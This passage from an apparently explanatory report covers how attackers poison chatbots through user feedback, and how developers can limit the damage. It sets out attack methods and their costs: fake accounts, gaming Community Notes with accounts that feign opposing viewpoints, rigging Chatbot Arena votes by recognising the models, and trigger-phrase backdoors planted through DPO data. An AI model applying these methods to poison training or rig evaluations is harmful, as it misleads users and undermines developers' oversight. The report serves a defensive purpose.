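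### Ten new accounts against two established raters

The alternative to blocking fake accounts is to outweigh them. Suppose reviewers have checked $n$ of a person's ratings and agreed with $u$ of them, and the developer gives that person's next rating a weight of

$$\frac{u+1}{n+20}.$$

This stricter version of the accuracy score for people who report posts gives newcomers a starting weight of 0.05 instead of 0.5. Two established raters, each right in 90 of 95 checked cases, give an answer a thumbs-down, while ten new accounts give it a thumbs-up.

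| Raters | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Two established raters | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| Ten new accounts | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The same ten after three accurate ratings each | 0.17 | 1.74 |

The established raters easily outweigh the ten new accounts at first. But the new accounts win once each has correctly rated three easy answers, which takes only 30 honest ratings in total. Getting caught also has little effect, since one rejected rating lowers an account's weight only from 0.174 to 0.167.

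Changing the 20 in the formula to 200 would force each fake account to submit 13 accurate ratings. But an honest newcomer would then have a weight of just 0.20 after 50 accurate ratings.

### EigenTrust and the influence limiter

The developer can also base trust on who trusts whom. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed this in 2003 for networks in which people share files directly with each other. Members judge the files they receive, and judgements by trusted members count for more. The program starts with a guess at everyone's trust and repeats this calculation until the values settle:

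$$t_j \leftarrow (1-a)\sum_i C_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j.$$

Here $t_j$ is member $j$'s trust, and $C_{ij}$ is the share of member $i$'s trust that goes to $j$. The operator divides a fixed amount of trust, set by $a$, among a few members it trusts from the start, and $p_j$ is member $j$'s share of that amount.

Suppose $a$ is 0.2 and the operator starts by trusting only Priya. Priya gives all her trust to Adam, who gives 90 percent of his back to her and, by mistake, 10 percent to a fake account. The fake accounts vouch only for each other. Priya ends up with 47 percent of all trust, Adam with 38 percent and the fake accounts with 15 percent. Creating more accounts doesn't help the attacker, because the fake accounts' total is 15 percent whether there are two of them or 2,000. That total would be zero if the attacker hadn't fooled Adam.

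Donato, Paniccia and colleagues note that EigenTrust resisted three kinds of group attack but did poorly against one that combined two kinds of malicious member. In such an attack, some accounts can earn trust by behaving well and pass it on to others that misbehave. Chatbot users also don't normally rate each other, so a developer would have to infer who trusts whom, perhaps from how often their ratings agree.

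Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, limit the damage fake accounts can do. Their system predicts whether a particular user will like an item, and each rating by someone else shifts the prediction. Once that user rates the item, the system can work out whether each shift made the prediction better or worse, and it raises or lowers the rater's credit accordingly.

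A rater's next rating can never do more damage than the credit that rater has earned, plus a small allowance of $c/n$. An attacker with $n$ fake identities can therefore do a total net damage of at most

$$n \times \frac{c}{n} = c.$$

If the operator sets $c = 1$ and prepares for 1,000 fake identities, each new account can do at most 0.001 units of damage. An attacker also gains almost nothing from easy ratings, because when the system already predicts correctly that people will like an answer, another thumbs-up barely changes the prediction.

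This protection also makes the system ignore useful ratings from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows with $\log(n/c)$. With $c = 1$, preparing for 10,000 fake identities instead of 100 roughly doubles the loss. A system that had to withstand an unlimited number of fake identities would have to ignore everyone. Resnick and Sami also proved that no other method can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case, since a knowledgeable rater and a random guesser look alike until they have rated many items.

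The limit covers only immediate damage. An attacker might submit a rating that does little harm at first but distorts later predictions, and the system wouldn't penalize it. The system also needs an honest final verdict on each item, which a chatbot developer might have to get from hired reviewers. And an attacker could earn credit by rating recipes, then use it to promote a false claim about a medicine. The system might treat the two as canceling out, even though the false claim would harm users more than the recipe ratings helped them.

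*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a later design that also limits the damage from each malicious user. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes conflict, so a minority would be protected without adopting the majority's preferences.

### Community Notes and agreement between opponents

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets users attach short notes to misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the equation that predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$:

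$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

- $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how much more or less generous this user is.
- $f_u$ is the user's viewpoint, a number that usually corresponds to political orientation, and $f_n$ is the note's viewpoint.
- $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for all of that. X shows the note only if $i_n$ is above 0.40.

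The software fits values to the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on $i_n$ is five times the penalty on $f_n$ (0.15 against 0.03), so when all of a note's supporters share a viewpoint, the software attributes most of their approval to that viewpoint rather than to the note's quality.

A simplified calculation of the effect sets $\mu$ and $i_u$ to 0.17, applies the penalties once per rating, and fixes the raters' viewpoints at 0.5 or −0.5.

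| Twenty ratings of a note | $i_n$ | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from each side, all "helpful" | 0.57 | Yes |
| Twenty from one side, all "helpful" | 0.28 | No |
| Ten "helpful" from one side, ten "not helpful" from the other | 0.14 | No |

Two hundred supporters from one side would produce the same 0.28 as twenty. Fake accounts that all share one viewpoint therefore achieve very little, however many there are.

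But the software infers viewpoints from past ratings, so an attacker can build accounts that appear to disagree. In the second row of the table, one more "helpful" rating from an account with a viewpoint of −0.4 would raise the note's score from 0.28 to 0.41. X also requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side, so an attacker would need at least four such accounts.

Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack on X's real rating data. They trained a small program to predict a note's values from its text, then had 100 simulated accounts each rate 100 notes according to an assigned viewpoint. The accounts ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many ratings from such accounts would push a note above the threshold.

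They report that fewer than ten ratings would be enough to push up to 10.7 percent of notes in the lower half of scores over the threshold. That figure assumes viewpoints anywhere between −1 and 1. With the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached, the figure is 7.0 percent. No note already rated clearly unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings.

The estimated cost was $30.50 per note: ten accounts with phone numbers at $3 a month each, and ten ratings at 5 cents each. This leaves out the ratings needed to build each account's record. At 100 per account, they would add about $50, though the attacker could reuse the accounts. Selvam and colleagues also tested only the core of the system, and X has other defences, including a search for accounts that often rate the same notes.

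X has since added a defence based on this work. It asks contributors to rate certain notes and calculates a separate score from those ratings. If the two scores differ too much, the note stays hidden, so an attacker can no longer rely on choosing which notes to rate. If X asked a random 1 percent of contributors about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its reputation.

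Attackers can also hide helpful notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. When about 20 percent of raters coordinated against helpful notes with one viewpoint, all of those notes stayed hidden and other notes were unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5 percent could be enough.

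Even uncoordinated bad raters broke the system once they made up about 12 percent of all raters. The software removes raters who match its decisions less than two-thirds of the time. This filter caught most bad raters when they made up less than 12 percent, but above that level they changed the decisions and so appeared accurate. Truong and colleagues used simulated raters, and even without bad ones the system hid 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes, so their exact thresholds are uncertain.

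Real people can attack such a system without fake accounts. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as unhelpful. The note had been public, but lost that status after about a day. The timing suggests that the request worked but doesn't prove it. The reporters found at least twenty similar requests by this channel and another. Identity checks wouldn't have stopped these subscribers, since each may have been a different person with one account.

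A chatbot developer would struggle to copy Community Notes, because the method needs many people to rate the same text and most chatbot answers have one reader. The developer could show selected answers to many users, but agreement between political opponents, though a useful sign on divisive subjects, would still mean little for a claim about an obscure company, because people have no opposing views on it.

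### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Two studies from January 2025 tested attacks on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Their votes determine a public ranking, which AI companies use in their publicity. The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that people can't favour a particular model. The researchers ran the attacks in simulations based on about 1.7 million real votes.

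*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* shows that hiding models' names offers little protection. When the researchers asked seven models "Who are you?", each model's replies revealed its name or maker more than 90 percent of the time. Chatbot Arena discards votes when a reply reveals the model's identity, so the researchers also trained simple programs to recognise models by how often their replies used particular words. With well-chosen prompts, these programs were right more than 95 percent of the time for most models.

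For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers collecting data on the live website asked models to identify themselves so that the site would discard the researchers' own votes. From the replies, they identified 64 unreleased models from 10 companies but could not identify 14 others.

An attacker who recognises a model can vote for it every time it appears. In the simulation, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 votes, but the attacker had to start about 45,000 conversations to cast them because the model rarely appeared. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127 votes and 206,000 conversations. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move. The last one rose four places after 381 votes.

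*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* found a more efficient method. All the ratings depend on one another, so an attacker can help a model by voting in matchups that don't include it, for example against the model ranked just above it. In the paper's main comparison, 20,000 votes raised the chosen models by about ten places on average with this method, compared with four when the attacker voted only in matchups that included the chosen model. The abstract says that far fewer votes, in the hundreds, can also improve a ranking.

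The cost of an attack depends on how many conversations one account can hold and on what each account and each conversation costs:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations, $m$ is the limit for each account, and $c_{\text{detector}}$ is the cost of training a program to recognise the model. Without defences, an attacker would pay little beyond the $440 for that program.

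If Chatbot Arena allowed 100 conversations per account and asked for a phone number, the attacker who needed 45,000 conversations would need 450 accounts, but could verify them with American numbers for $117. A rule against reusing prompts could be much more expensive for the attacker. The first study estimated that it would add $2.20 per conversation, or $99,000 in this case, because the attacker would have to train a new program for every prompt. But the second study's program could tell 25 models apart with about 79 percent accuracy on prompts it had never seen, so an attacker might not need to retrain it.

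Checks on votes helped only partly. Chatbot Arena could discard votes that contradict the models' past results, such as a win for a model that nearly always loses. The more efficient attack still gained six or seven places under the strictest version of this rule. Another check looked for unusual voting, but an attacker could cut its detection rate to 20 percent by casting about a fifth of their votes normally. This reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15 percent.

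Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on use and a check for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Its operators told the researchers that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

Rigging a public ranking is different from poisoning a model's training. Someone who rigs Chatbot Arena can watch the ranking change and adjust their votes, while someone rating ChatGPT can't see the effect of their ratings. These studies are good evidence that simple account checks are cheap to get around, but they can't show how many ratings it would take to change a model.

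### Making honesty the best strategy

Some researchers want to remove the incentive to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who know how a developer combines ratings may misreport their preferences to steer the model. A method for combining ratings is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever everyone else does.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods lack this property. In one example, one rater cares only about how detailed an answer is, and a second cares only about how friendly it is. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness.

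| | Answer A | Answer B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters honest | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | A |
| First rater pretends to dislike friendliness | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | B |

If the first rater lies, they get an answer worth 0.75 to them instead of 0.5, and the second rater gets nothing. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

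But a method that gives raters no incentive to lie can leave them much less satisfied on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case, or 1 percent with 100 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about elections, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. In some situations, both approaches are terrible for everyone else.

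*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines a related method, random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a lie affects the outcome only if the liar is picked, and then the liar gets a worse outcome. But someone who controls 10 percent of the accounts has a 10 percent chance of deciding the outcome.

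Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates how much each rater values each quality of an answer, then takes the median across raters. If five raters' values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the last rater can claim 500 without moving the median from 3. To allow for uncertainty, the method judges each possible model using the worst plausible median.

This makes the method approximately strategyproof. The most that a person can gain by lying is proportional to

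$$\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons each rater makes, $d$ is the number of qualities, and $\kappa$ is larger when those comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. The limit holds with probability $1-\delta$. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the possible gain.

The guarantee requires that a rater's opinion of an answer is a weighted sum of known qualities, and that the developer can adjust each quality independently. The developer also chooses which answers people compare. Chatbot users choose their own prompts, and most rate too few answers for anyone to estimate their preferences well. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved their results mathematically but did not test the method on a language model.

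A median also doesn't stop fake accounts, because each one counts as another rater. If six fake accounts that all claim 500 join the five raters above, the median becomes 500. Strategyproof methods protect against people who misstate their preferences, but a company that rewards answers recommending its own shoes may be reporting its preferences honestly.

Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that can reward truthful opinions even when nobody knows the right answer, for example by comparing people's reports with one another. These might suit hired annotators, but an attacker who expects to earn more from a changed model than from the payment would still lie. An attacker could also submit the same false reports from a group of fake accounts and collect the payments.

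### What AI developers use

There is little public evidence that AI developers apply these methods to users' ratings. Meta filtered out unreliable users when it trained BlenderBot 3x, but that was a research chatbot and the filter made little difference. Cai and Li observe that earlier research on annotators' incentives mostly assumes that annotators are contracted professionals, and they tested their own filter only on simulated users.

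OpenAI and Anthropic don't say in their help pages on training whether a new account's rating counts as much as an old one's, or whether they look for groups of related accounts. They already have reasons to detect fraud, so they may well give new accounts less weight and look for such groups, but not disclose it because that would show attackers how the checks work. xAI's work on Community Notes doesn't show how the company treats ratings of Grok either.

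A chatbot company has information that Douceur's network lacked, including payment details, devices, internet addresses and months of ordinary use. Together, these are harder to fake than a phone number. A company that removes users' IDs before training, as Anthropic does, could still keep a reliability score with each rating.

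## How can a developer limit damage from feedback it failed to filter?

A developer can limit the damage during training by restricting how much any account, topic or rating can change the model. It can also test each new version, monitor it after release and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Researchers have tested few of the training methods on poisoned language models, and none on a model the size of a leading chatbot. Developers routinely use release checks, but these are poor at detecting a change in the model's behavior on one narrow subject.

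### Limits on accounts and topics

The simplest limit is a cap on training records per account. Without one, a few people can supply much of the data. In *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) used emails from the energy company Enron as a stand-in for user data. The median sender had two records, but one had 5,049. They trained GPT-2 small (125 million parameters) on at most 2, 5 or 10 records per sender. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 23.0, 19.9 and 19.5, respectively. Raising the cap from five to ten barely helped, so a developer can probably set it fairly low.

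An attacker can get around the per-account limit by using more accounts. Getting 250 records into the training set takes 25 accounts if the limit is ten records each, and 125 if it is two. With American phone numbers at $0.26 each, verifying those accounts would cost $6.50 or $32.50. The limit is much more useful if feedback from new accounts also carries little weight at first.

The developer also has to decide which records to keep. On the Enron data, keeping each sender's longest records gave slightly better results than choosing at random (a perplexity of 34.95 against 35.23 in one comparison). But an attacker who knew this rule could write long conversations to get them kept, so random choice seems worth the small loss in performance.

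A limit on the number of ratings used per topic protects subjects that few people rate. If an attacker supplies 250 of the 260 ratings about an obscure company and the developer keeps 20 at random, about 19 of those will still be the attacker's, but that is well below the 50 to 90 poisoned records that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a trigger phrase in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A stricter developer could refuse to train on the subject until enough established users had rated it. Neither rule would stop someone who attached a trigger phrase to prompts on many subjects.

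### Small weights and the reference model

Developers can also give user ratings a small weight relative to other rewards, as Meta did with hearts. Suppose all rewards run from 0 to 1, and poisoning raises a false answer's heart score by 0.5. With a weight of 0.1, this raises the total reward by 0.05. The helpfulness reward, which had a weight of 0.7, cancels that increase if it scores the false answer about 0.07 lower than a true one.

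But if the helpfulness model scores the two answers about equally, even a weight of 0.05 can decide the result. Because Meta trained on the best-scoring answer to each prompt, a false answer would need to score only slightly higher. A small weight therefore protects well against rude or useless answers, which the other rewards penalise, but poorly against plausible false claims about obscure subjects.

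Another restraint is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy from before training. With this penalty, the best possible model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives a false answer one time in a thousand, and poisoning makes its reward 0.4 higher than that of every other answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, the false answer appears 5.2 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.4$, it appears only 0.27 percent of the time, but the stronger penalty holds back honest improvements in the same way.

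Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024). They poisoned 4 or 5 percent of the pairs used for DPO so that a trigger phrase would produce harmful answers. The attack became more effective as they lowered $\beta$ and as they made more passes through the data. A theoretical study, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), is consistent with the result for $\beta$. It gives a number of poisoned examples sufficient for an attack, and that number grows with $\beta$ and with the distance between the attacker's target and the reference model.

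Repeated updates can defeat the penalty if each one uses the latest release as its new reference. In the example with $\beta = 0.4$, each update could multiply the odds of the false answer by about 2.7. After four updates, the false answer would appear 5.2 percent of the time, the same as with the weaker penalty. A developer can prevent this gradual drift by also measuring the distance from an older model it trusts.

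All of these restraints have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Yang and colleagues measured this for their method of removing the most influential pairs, using a simple model built on numerical features of text. With 30 percent of choices reversed, they measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker had reversed the most influential pairs, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018, and giving them less weight cut it to 0.064. Removal helped much less against an attacker with a specific target, where adding it to a penalty reduced the distance only from 0.130 to 0.118. Few large products are likely to face an attacker who controls 30 percent of their feedback, and with fewer reversed choices, the defences could distort the model more than the attack did.

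### Separate models that vote

A developer can also split the training data into groups, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved how much protection this gives an image classifier. Each record goes into exactly one group, so adding or removing it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up has $V_2$, then $k$ such changes can't alter the result as long as

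$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k+1.$$

If 20 models split 15 to 5, the margin is ten, so no four changes can reverse the result. The proof holds whatever the poisoned records contain, and the developer doesn't have to find them.

The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test results against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs.

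*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to language models. Text is harder to protect than a single label because each word affects the words that follow, so the models have to vote on each token before generating the next. In one test, 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model each learned from 100 examples how to choose the right software tool for a request. In the median case, an attacker had to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the group choose a particular wrong tool. The group chose correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without this training. But running the copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy.

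Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters each, on preference data. The guarantees were weak. With plain voting, they could guarantee for 10 to 46 percent of prompts, depending on the model, that changing nine records would not change the first token of the answer. The groups did much better against an actual attack, which poisoned 10 percent of the data to make a model bring up a chosen name, such as Tesla. In the worst case, the attack succeeded 48.9 percent of the time on a single model and 5.7 percent on the group.

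The proof can't explain that improvement, because poisoning 10 percent of the data is enough to reach all 20 models. One possible reason is that each model was trained on only a twentieth of the poisoned records, too few to teach it the behaviour.

Ghitu and Wicker split the data by record, so one busy user could influence many of the models. If each user had supplied 100 of the tool-choice examples, three attackers could have made the 249 changes. A chatbot company should instead put all of an account's records into the same group, so that each account could change only one vote, however much feedback it sent. If the company assigned accounts to groups at random, someone with 20 accounts would still influence about 13 of 20 models, so the company would also need to put accounts that seem related into the same group.

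### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

The usual purpose of differential privacy is to stop others from working out what someone's data contained, but its limit on the influence of each record also restrains attackers. In the user-level version, the limit covers everything that one account has submitted. If $D$ is the data without the attacker and $D'$ also includes $k$ attacking accounts, then for any set $S$ of possible models,

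$$\Pr[M(D')\in S] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D)\in S].$$

Here $M$ is the training procedure, which includes random noise, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means a stricter limit. $S$ could be all the models that repeat a certain false claim. The table uses $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that training without the attacker would produce such a model.

| Attacking accounts | Largest possible factor | Largest possible chance of such a model |
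|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.016% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 0.074% |
| 10 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 22,026 | No limit |

The limit is useful against one or two accounts but soon becomes too loose to matter as the number of accounts grows. Practical training methods usually provide a weaker guarantee, which adds a small probability $\delta$ to the right-hand side for one account. For ten accounts at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the added term is about $227\delta$.

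In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) proved a version of this limit for changed records and then attacked small statistical models trained with such noise. The attacks became more effective as they changed more records or relaxed the privacy setting. In one test, they altered 100 of 1,598 records about red wine to push the model towards giving a poor wine a high rating. At that setting, the theoretical limit for 100 records was a factor of about $10^{43}$, which is too large to rule out any attack. None of their attacks did as much damage as the theory allowed. The real protection may be better than the guarantee, or a more effective attack may exist.

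To apply the limit to users of a language model, Chua and colleagues tested a method that picks a random batch of $n$ users at each step. It averages the parameter changes suggested by each user's records, shrinks that average to a maximum length $C$, and combines the results:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat g_i + \text{noise}\right), \qquad \lVert \hat g_i\rVert \le C.$$

Within a step, the sender with 5,049 emails can therefore influence the model no more than a sender with one email can. The shrinking limits influence even without the noise, and the noise makes the model worse at predicting text. In a simpler method, which kept ten emails per sender, noise raised GPT-2's perplexity from 19.5 to 28.5 at $\varepsilon = 8$ and to 35.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$. The method with equal limits per user gave similar results. Chua and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted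 text and did not try to poison them.

The noise harms the model less when there are many users. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) mentions earlier work that trained small next-word predictors on data from more than 700,000 users at $\varepsilon = 4.6$. But at that setting, a single account can still change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of up to about 99.

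The standard method has had problems with larger models. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried it with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. They used $\varepsilon = 16$, which allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost nine million. The model identified people's preferred answer in 55 percent of test pairs, compared with 64 percent after ordinary DPO, and training took six times as long.

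Jiang and colleagues then designed a method that needs fewer computing resources and hides only which of two answers a person preferred. It randomly selects a minority of votes and reverses their effect, while strengthening the effect of the rest, so the average effect stays the same. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the 3-billion-parameter model came within about a percentage point of ordinary DPO. The method also worked on models with up to 32 billion parameters.

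Adding noise does little to stop a group of attackers, because it doesn't change the average effect of their votes. A hundred false votes push the model about as hard as they would without the noise. The guarantee applies only to single votes, so at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ ten votes from one account allow a factor of 148. It also assumes that the prompt and answers are fixed, but a chatbot's user can choose the prompt. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies how to protect everything a user contributes, but its guarantees are theoretical.

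### What has been tried on large models

| Method | Largest language model in these tests | Tested against poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on records per account | GPT-2 | No |
| Small weight for user ratings | Meta AI, a commercial chatbot | No |
| Penalty for leaving the reference model | 7 billion parameters | Yes |
| Separate models that vote | 4 billion parameters | Yes |
| Differential privacy for single votes | 32 billion parameters | No |
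| User-level differential privacy | GPT-2 | No |

Researchers have tested some of these methods against an attacker, but not the ones they have tried on the largest models. In their published accounts of training on user feedback, OpenAI, Meta and Cursor don't mention user-level differential privacy or separate models that vote. They have disclosed more about what happens once a new version is ready.

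### Testing an update before release

A general benchmark can easily miss a planted claim, as it did in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. If poisoning changes the answers to 5 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions, the score moves by at most 0.05 percentage points, and the benchmark won't contain any questions about most little-known companies.

A developer can learn more by comparing the new model's answers with the previous model's than by comparing their scores. Suppose both versions answer the same 10,000 prompts, and the attack substantially changes 20 of the answers. That is 0.2 percent of the total, but if all 20 are among 50 prompts about one company, 40 percent of the answers on that subject have changed, and someone should read them. This works only if the developer's prompts cover the subject the attack targets.

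It can therefore write hidden test questions about likely targets, such as medicines, elections, banks and popular products. These should be open questions in ordinary wording, because a model can prefer a false statement in a multiple-choice test without ever writing it. The developer should also keep them secret, or attackers will choose other subjects. If a false claim appears in a fraction $p$ of answers, the number of answers needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is roughly

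$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A developer would need to check about 300 answers on a subject to be likely to see a false claim that appears in 1 percent of them. Covering 10,000 subjects this thoroughly would take 3 million answers, and a person or program would have to recognise the false ones. The training data can narrow the search. If a few new accounts supplied most of the ratings on a subject, the developer could test that subject heavily and others lightly. Even a large set of ordinary questions is unlikely to contain an attacker's secret trigger phrase.

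Until the sycophancy incident in 2025, a test that detected a planted false claim might not have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users, while it used tests for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception mainly to track progress. A planted false claim would probably have counted as a hallucination. OpenAI later promised to let concerns about behaviour, including hallucination and deception, block a release.

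### Watching a staged release

In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. This works well for problems that affect everyone, but it can miss poisoning that affects only a narrow topic. Suppose users ask about a certain company 100 times a day, and a poisoned model repeats a false claim in a fifth of its answers. If 1 percent of users get the new version for a week, they will ask about the company around seven times and see the claim once or twice. They may not know it is false, so they may not complain.

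OpenAI says its small tests compare overall measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. One or two false answers would barely change those measures. It also said it might add an opt-in "alpha" phase for people who want to give direct feedback before a launch. That could attract more careful testers, but attackers could also volunteer and find out early whether their poisoning had worked.

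Monitoring each topic separately would make a narrow change easier to see, but it would also produce many false alarms. If a developer follows 10,000 topics and each has a 1 percent chance of looking unusual by accident, every release will produce about 100 false alarms. Reviewers could start with topics where the new model's answers differ from the old one's and the training data came from few accounts. When the model makes a false claim about a company or person, a complaint from them may be a better warning than any statistic, because they know the claim is false.

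### Rolling back and finding the cause

Before rolling back, a developer has to find out which version first contained the false claim. It can test the middle version of those it has kept, rule out the half that can't include the first bad one, and repeat. Finding the first bad version among 32 takes five rounds if the claim stayed in the model once it appeared. Restoring the version before the first bad one also removes everything the model has learned from honest users since then.

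The developer can instead train the current model on corrected examples, which sharply weakened the attack in Souly and colleagues' experiments. This is quicker, but Sanderson and colleagues found that clean training can hide poison without fully removing it. In either case, the developer has to remove the poisoned records from its stored data and retrain any reward model that learned from them, or the next update may bring the claim back.

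To find those records, staff can first search for conversations about the affected subject, then check whether the accounts behind them have other things in common. This would be easier with voting models that were each trained on a separate group of records. If only 2 of 20 models repeat the claim, the records responsible are probably in those two models' groups, a tenth of the data. Retraining without the suspected records would show whether they caused the change.

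Software can also rank records by how strongly each one is likely to have affected training. Pathmanathan and colleagues used such rankings to choose which records to poison, but did not test whether a developer could use them to trace an attack afterwards. With the best ranking, poisoning 0.5 percent of the records had about the same effect as poisoning 4 to 5 percent chosen at random. The most influential records for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for two other models, so a developer would have to calculate the ranking on its own model.

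All of this requires a log that shows which records went into each model version and which records came from the same account. A random code for each account, used in place of the user's ID, would be enough, but it would preserve some of the link between users and their records that companies remove for privacy. Strong differential privacy creates a similar conflict because it is meant to make the effect of any one person's data too small to detect.

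### Fast and slow updates

A fast update cycle lets a model learn sooner from honest users, but it leaves less time to inspect each version. If a developer releases a new version every five hours and takes a week to notice an attack, it will have released more than 30 versions by then. If each release produced 100 false alarms, reviewers would face nearly 500 a day. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It had far more time to inspect each one and still missed the sycophancy, so a slow cycle helps only if the tests cover the right behaviour.

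A developer can delay training on feedback to allow time to check it. For example, it could release a new version every five hours but hold each rating for a week. During that week, it could check whether hundreds of new accounts had praised the same claim, and remove their ratings before they affected anyone. The model would always be learning from feedback at least a week old, which would matter for a chatbot that discusses the news but much less for a program that learns when to suggest a line of code.

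Developers could also set the delay according to the risk. Cursor Tab needs fresh user reactions to the current model's suggestions to decide when to show one, and programmers see a bad suggestion before they accept it. Feedback about medicines or elections could wait for a monthly update with hidden questions and human review. If both kinds of feedback train the same model, they change the same parameters, so the developer would still need to check whether the fast updates had changed answers on the sensitive subjects.
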